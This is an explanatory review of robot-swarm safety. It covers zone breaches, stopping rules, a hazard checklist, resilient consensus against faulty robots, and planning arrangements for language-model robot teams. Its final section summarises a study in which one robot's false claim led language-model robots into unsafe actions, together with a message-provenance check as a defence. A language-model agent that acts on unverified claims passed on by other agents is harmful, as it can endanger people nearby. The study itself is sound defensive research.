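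The breach of the red zone is unsurprising and hardly depends on emergence. The zone takes up 11 per cent of the floor, and the robots had no rule against entering it. If five robots moved independently and spent equal time everywhere, at least one would be in the red zone 46 per cent of the time. The real robots were there 37 per cent of the time. A single robot would also have breached the zone sooner or later, so the crowding in the amber zone is better evidence of how the group behaves.

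In the simple simulation, robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were working, which is closer to the hypothetical logjam that Perlo and colleagues describe. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn of "livelock", in which robots keep moving but make no progress. They plan to set a new random limit each time on how long a robot can spend on avoidance, so that robots facing each other don't keep making the same move.

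The model checker can't make up for gaps in the simulations, because Abeywickrama and colleagues built its model from averaged simulation data. It examines every path in the model, but a rare jam that never occurred in the simulations would be missing. Combining methods is therefore sensible. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report similar advice from a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, which was to gather evidence from both simulated and physical tests. The workshop dealt with inspection robots, not swarms.

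Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit to keep the robots away from it. If the beacon's battery ran out, every robot would lose the warning at once. A raised strip on the floor would stop the robots without a battery, because the example requirements limit them to steps no higher than half a centimetre. However, people hurrying out of a burning building could trip over it.

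### Stopping a swarm

When a fire alarm goes off, the cloakroom robots could all freeze or all drive to a parking area. Freezing may leave some in front of the exit, while parking sends them through a crowd. If no robot ever enters the red zone, freezing becomes the better choice. This is a good reason to enforce the zone strictly even on ordinary evenings, when a robot straying into it for a few seconds does no harm.

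A stop message also has to reach every robot. One AERoS requirement assumes that communications have failed completely in 10 per cent of the swarm. In a swarm of 100, ten robots would then miss the message and keep driving. To prevent this, each robot could stop by itself if it received no message for a few seconds. Healthy robots that wandered out of range would also stop, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous.

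People have to deal with the robots that stop. At one trained person for every 5 to 20 robots, a swarm of 100 needs at least five people on duty, so it depends on human help more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

### A checklist with ten questions

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions for engineers to answer before deploying a swarm. Its main example is a hypothetical group of 100 floating "bubblebots" that measure pollution in a harbour and display the results with coloured lights.

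The first four questions ask whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether someone can analyse failures afterwards, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover three kinds of danger, each for a single robot and for the swarm:

| | One bubblebot | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird tries to eat it | The robots gather in one place and damage boats |
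| Behavioural harm | It shows the wrong colour and alarms people | Pollution goes undetected |
| Security | Someone reprograms it | Someone adds robots that give false readings |

Asking each question twice is the checklist's main strength, because an engineer who is satisfied with one bubblebot still has to think about 100 of them in the same corner of the harbour. Hunt and Hauert also apply the questions to a warehouse, asking whether the swarm could block exit routes, the same hazard as in the cloakroom. The checklist is deliberately preliminary. It sets no limits and doesn't specify who decides whether an answer is good enough, so it works best for finding hazards before a process like AERoS sets limits for them.

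Bubblebots that lose power or have a broken sensor or motor would turn themselves off, much as suggested above for the e-pucks. This suits a floating robot, which can drift until harbour staff collect it, but a cloakroom robot that switched itself off in a doorway would be in the way.

To make failures easier to analyse, Hunt and Hauert suggest "black boxes" that record what the robots sense, do and send to one another. Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require something similar. Investigators of a swarm failure would have to combine the recordings, because they couldn't tell from one robot's log why three robots jammed. Hunt and Hauert also mention an overhead camera, which might be simpler indoors.

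### Standards and proposals

No published ISO, IEEE or ASTM standard appears to cover the safety of a swarm's emergent behaviour. In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues found that ISO's standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots, and that none of the newer guidance they reviewed on autonomous systems and machine learning was aimed at swarms. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, lists current ISO robot standards and three IEEE projects, on benchmarks for AI agents, robot agility and the evaluation of embodied AI, but none of these standards or projects is specifically about swarms.

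The situation for drones is similar. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, lists ASTM's work on uncrewed aircraft, ISO 21384-3 and a European risk assessment method under standards for individual drones. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* uses sources up to 2023, and none of these reviews is complete, so they may omit a specialised standard.

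Swarm developers can still follow more general standards such as ISO 12100 and R15.08-2, but they have to work out for themselves how many robots to test together and with how many faults.

Perlo and colleagues call for industry-led standards for components, scenarios, systems and swarms, and for more research on the safety of robots that act in groups. They don't specify what a swarm standard should contain. Based on Bjerknes and Winfield's results, a modest first standard could require manufacturers to state the largest swarm they have tested and how it behaved when the motors failed in a tenth of the robots but their other parts kept working.

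In TII's more ambitious proposal, drones would check one another's data before relying on it, and a few powerful "mother" drones would supervise many cheap ones and take over if one behaved erratically. If a mother drone failed, a neighbouring one would replace it. This would make it easier to intervene, but the swarm would lose some of the independence from central control that makes swarms attractive. TII also discusses having faulty machines shut themselves down permanently, an idea based on programmed cell death. That may be reasonable for machines on the ground, but a drone would have to land first.

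### How close such swarms are to real use

When Winfield reviewed the field in December 2015, he knew of only one real application of swarm robotics, self-steering parachutes that stay close together so that supplies don't land far apart. TII's later paper still reports few real-world examples to build on. Swarms also have almost no accident records. Drone shows and warehouse fleets are much larger than most laboratory swarms, but they follow central plans, so their accident records provide little evidence about emergent behaviour.

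The cloakroom swarm is also far from ready for public use. The physical tests totalled less than 17 minutes, in a room with five robots, three carriers and no guests. Hunt and Hauert thought in 2020 that engineers could most likely design safe swarms with the technology of the time. They may be right about the robots, but a successful test with five wouldn't show that 50 are safe. Developers would have to enlarge the swarm in steps, break some robots on purpose at each step, and test with trained staff acting as guests before letting in the public.

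## One robot misleading the rest of a group

Robots in a group act on what other robots report, so one faulty robot can mislead healthy ones. In the e-puck swarm, a robot with broken motors held the others back because its lights kept marking it as a working member. A faulty robot can also mislead the group when robots share measurements or use language models to discuss a plan.

### How averaging helps and how it spreads an error

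In an invented example, five hospital robots need to know the distance from the lift to the top of a staircase. Four of them measure it with their own sensors, and each measurement is slightly off. If the errors are random, independent and similar in size, the average of the four measurements typically has half the error of one. The fifth robot, which has never been near the stairs, also gets a usable figure.

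In a large group, a robot can usually receive messages only from its neighbours. Engineers therefore use a consensus algorithm, in which each robot repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its neighbours' estimates and sends out the result. After enough rounds, all the robots hold nearly the same value, without a central computer.

Four of the hospital robots measure 9, 10, 10 and 11 metres. The fifth has a broken sensor and reports 50 in every round, whatever the others send. If all five hear one another, each working robot calculates

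(9 + 10 + 10 + 11 + 50) / 5 = 18

In the next round, it averages four values of 18 and one of 50, which gives 24.4. Every further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50.

| Round | Estimate of the four working robots |
|---|---|
| Start | 9 to 11 m |
| 1 | 18.0 m |
| 2 | 24.4 m |
| 3 | 29.5 m |
| 10 | 45.7 m |
| 20 | 49.5 m |

A robot that relied on this estimate would still be driving at full speed when it reached the stairs. Adding robots only delays the error. With one broken robot and 99 working ones that all start at 10 metres, the estimate is 10.4 metres after the first round but 35 metres after a hundred. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that a single robot can pull a group arbitrarily far from its starting values just by not following the averaging rule.

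### Discarding the extremes

Resilient consensus limits this influence. A common version, the W-MSR algorithm, uses a number *F*, which is how many bad robots the group should tolerate. In each round, every robot does the following:

1. It compares its neighbours' values with its own.
2. It discards the *F* highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
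4. It averages what is left with its own value.

With *F* = 1, the first round in the hospital looks like this:

| Robot's own value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 50 and 9 | 10, 10, 11 | 10.33 |
| 10 | 50 and 9 | 10, 10, 11 | 10.33 |
| 11 | 50 and 9 | 11, 10, 10 | 10.33 |

In the second round, the first robot moves to 10.25 metres and the others stay where they are. The group settles at 10.33 metres. No robot has to work out which of the others is broken, and *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes this as the method's main advantage.

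The broken robot still has a small effect. Three robots discard its 50 as their one high value and a good measurement, 9, as their one low value. As a result, the group settles 0.33 metres above 10, the average of the four good measurements. If the broken robot always reported 0, the group would settle at 9.67.

The algorithm guarantees only that the result lies between the lowest and highest starting values of the working robots. Saulnier and colleagues simulated an especially bad case, with 20 robots in a circle and one bad robot that was everyone's neighbour. The group settled at 5.4 when the bad robot reported 4, and at 9.5 when it reported 11. Both results were within the guaranteed range, so the guarantee does little to limit a bad robot's influence if the working robots' own measurements differ widely.

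### How densely the robots must be connected

A robot that discards some of its neighbours' values needs enough neighbours to have values left. If there are at most *F* bad robots in the whole group, the network has to be "(*F*+1, *F*+1)-robust". This means that for any two separate sets of robots, either every robot in one of the sets has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own set, or at least *F* + 1 robots across the two sets do.

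A group may also contain many bad robots, but never more than *F* among the neighbours of any one working robot. It is then enough for the network to be "(2*F*+1)-robust", according to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012). This means that, of any two separate sets of robots, at least one contains a robot with at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours (three if *F* = 1) outside its set.

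The five hospital robots all hear one another, so they meet the first condition for one bad robot and would meet it even for two. But having many links isn't always enough. For example, ten robots could be split evenly between two rooms, with each robot hearing the four others in its room and exactly one in the other room. If the robots in one room all start at 9 metres and those in the other at 11, then with *F* = 1 each robot discards the only value that differs from its own. The two rooms never agree, even though no robot is faulty.

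Checking a network for this property takes too long for large groups, because the number of pairs of sets roughly triples with each added robot. Saulnier and colleagues avoid the check by dividing the floor into cells, each containing the points closest to one robot, and linking robots whose cells touch. They prove that such a network can always tolerate one bad robot. If robots also hear their neighbours' neighbours, it can tolerate two.

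Their simulation with 100 robots, two of them bad, shows why *F* has to match the number of bad robots. With the denser links, the group rejected both bad robots when *F* was 2, but converged on the value of one of them when *F* was 1. The sparser network did better with *F* = 1, probably because no working robot happened to have two bad neighbours. Extra links can therefore spread an error further if there are more bad robots than the engineers planned for.

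*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) criticises W-MSR because some fixed networks are too sparse for it and because engineers must estimate the number of bad robots in advance. It favours a rule under which robots never fully give up their original values. If the hospital robots gave equal weight to their own first measurement and the current average of all five, they would settle at about 17 metres on average, which is much better than 50 but still dangerous near a staircase.

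### When the outlier is right

Suppose builders have opened a second staircase 3 metres from the lift, and only the fifth robot has been there since. It correctly reports 3 metres, but the other four discard its value, just as they discarded the 50, and keep estimating that the nearest stairs are about 10 metres away.

It would help if a second robot also kept reporting 3 metres, because the others can discard only one of the two reports in each round and would gradually move to 3. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) sets out conditions under which a network using W-MSR can reach a value outside its starting range in this way. But two robots with the same sensor fault would move the group to a wrong value just as effectively. The method also gives no protection if one software error affects every robot, as in the fleet failures described earlier.

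Waiting for a second robot to confirm a report also takes time. Saulnier and colleagues simulated robots mapping a hallway while one of them falsely reported that part of it was blocked. With plain averaging, the other robots believed the report and never explored that part. With W-MSR, they found that it was open, but one typical robot needed 26 steps to finish its map instead of 13, because more than one robot had to look at each spot.

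For hazards such as stairs, slowing the robots after any single report of danger would probably be safer than averaging their reports. The robots would speed up again only after a second robot had checked and agreed that it was safe. A broken sensor could then cause needless delays, but it couldn't send the group down the stairs.

### Finding the faulty robot

Discarding a broken robot's values still leaves it in the group. If *F* is 1, a second broken robot could mislead the others, so the group needs a way to identify faulty members. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists several methods. A robot can compare a neighbour's movements with a simulation of what a healthy robot would do, or several robots can compare their observations of the same neighbour. Another method imitates the immune system.

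Some faults are hard to detect because they come and go, and a check between occurrences would find nothing wrong. In a simulation in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), robots flew in formation behind a leader, and one of them occasionally gave a wrong relative position. A robot that steered by this information swerved off its path, and the error also affected another robot's path.

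False alarms are another problem. *Bugs with Features* (2025) reports simulations of 40 fault-free robots with 144 combinations of settings for the detection method. On average, each robot wrongly classed about one or two of its neighbours as faulty, which adds up to about 40 to 80 false alarms across the swarm. This may do little harm if robots only keep their distance from a suspect, but a swarm that expelled every suspect would soon have few robots left.

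In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), real robots removed misbehaving members using a shared digital ledger instead of a central controller. The trials started with eight robots in a one-square-metre arena and allowed up to 24 at a time. The robots checked for misbehaviour every two and a half minutes, an interval chosen to speed up the experiment. A bad robot could influence the others until the next check, so removal works best with a rule like W-MSR that limits the damage in the meantime.

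Removing robots can also leave the group without an ability it needs. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes five trials with eight real robots in which the researchers triggered random permanent failures. In one trial, both flying robots failed, and the remaining ground robots stopped the mission because they couldn't complete it alone. A swarm that expelled its only flying robots by mistake would be just as unable to complete such a mission.

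### Teams that plan in sentences

Some robot teams use language models to divide up their work. Researchers have tried three main arrangements:

- In a **central** arrangement, one model receives all the information and assigns every robot its next action.
- In a **peer-to-peer** arrangement, each robot has its own model, and the models exchange messages until they agree.
- A **mixed** arrangement has both. For example, a central model proposes a plan, each robot's model checks its own part, and the central model revises the plan if one of them objects.

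Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, made an early comparison using GPT-4. They simulated four tasks and ran ten trials for each group size. The table gives the success rate averaged over all group sizes, from 4 robots to the maximum shown. In the first mixed arrangement, the central model only starts the discussion. In the second, it revises its plan after feedback from the robots.

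| Task | Most robots | Peer-to-peer | Mixed, discussion | Central | Mixed, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing boxes between arms | 32 | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| The same, with possible collisions | 32 | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Collecting boxes in a warehouse | 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting heavy boxes together | 10 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

Central planning often did about as well as the feedback arrangement when there were few robots, but it fell behind as groups grew. However, it used the model much less. In the lifting task, the feedback arrangement used 15 times as many model calls and 22 times as much text as central planning, and the peer-to-peer arrangement used 37 times as many calls and 50 times as much text. The peer-to-peer models often repeated one another or kept proposing the same action.

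Peer-to-peer discussion takes more computation as the group grows because each model reads what the others have written. If every robot speaks once and reads all earlier comments, 4 robots read 6 comments in total and 32 robots read 496. Central planning also scales poorly, because all the robots have to upload their observations to the centre (*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, 2026).

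These success rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 could handle only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so long discussions failed when they exceeded that limit. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with the older GPT-3.5, the feedback arrangement's success in the first task fell from 82.5 to 27.5 per cent. The model's quality therefore mattered at least as much as the arrangement.

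A newer comparison, *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), favours peer-to-peer planning. It compared COHERENT, a central planner, with the researchers' own peer-to-peer system running on GPT-4o. The simulated teams combined two to four types of robot, including arms and drones, and did household tasks such as making sandwiches.

| Types of robot | Central: success | Peer-to-peer: success | Peer-to-peer: messages per robot |
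|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 53% | 80% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 56% | 86% | 3.9 |

The number of messages per robot hardly changed, so the total grew roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on about 30,000 examples from such tasks. It sent fewer than half as many messages and succeeded 96 per cent of the time with four types of robot.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yu and colleagues' robots first elect a leader to propose how to divide the work, which makes their system somewhat like the mixed arrangements. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that the most successful systems combine a central plan with local checks. The best choice also depends on the size of the task. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) simulated two robots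 on a road network and found that central planning was faster with few destinations, but that its advantage shrank as the number of destinations grew from two to nine.

Nobody knows whether these results hold for large teams. According to the survey, most systems perform worse as robots are added, and researchers have tested few systems with more than about ten robots. The success rates also measure finished tasks, so they are weak evidence of how safe a team would be near people.

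### Checking a claim before acting on it

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that a false claim from one robot could lead others to take unsafe actions. W-MSR can't prevent this because it relies on robots sorting the values they receive by size, which works for distances but not for sentences such as "the corridor is clear".

Huang and colleagues propose checking where a claim came from and what evidence supports it. Separate software examines each message before another robot or the central planner uses it, and classifies the claim as verified, unverified, contradicted by other information, or in need of a local check. Verified claims pass unchanged, while all others carry a warning not to treat them as proof of, for example, a clear area or someone's approval of an action. A hospital robot that received "the corridor is clear" with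 such a warning should check the corridor itself before driving on.

The check also applies to claims from trusted robots. This is sensible because checking only the sender's identity would miss false claims from a team member with a broken sensor, or from a working robot that passes on an error it received.

Huang and colleagues tested the check in six settings with one language model, Qwen3. The average share of cases with a safety violation fell from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent. The improvement varied from 12.5 to 50 percentage points, and each setting had only three runs, so the exact average is uncertain.

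The simulations were designed to provoke violations, so 36.6 per cent is not an estimate of how often robots would behave unsafely in ordinary use. Even with the check, about half of the violations remained, probably in part because the software only adds a warning and the language model may still act on the claim. Blocking every unverified claim might prevent more violations, but it would stop many true and useful messages, including a lone robot's correct warning about a new staircase. Huang and colleagues don't present the check as a complete defence, and they leave tests on larger teams of real robots to future work.

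They also found that written safety rules in each robot's instructions made it much better at recognising unsafe requests, but didn't ensure that later messages came with evidence. A team therefore needs both safety rules and a way to ensure that messages come with evidence. Each robot also needs its own scanner that can stop it before it hits a patient, whatever the other robots report.
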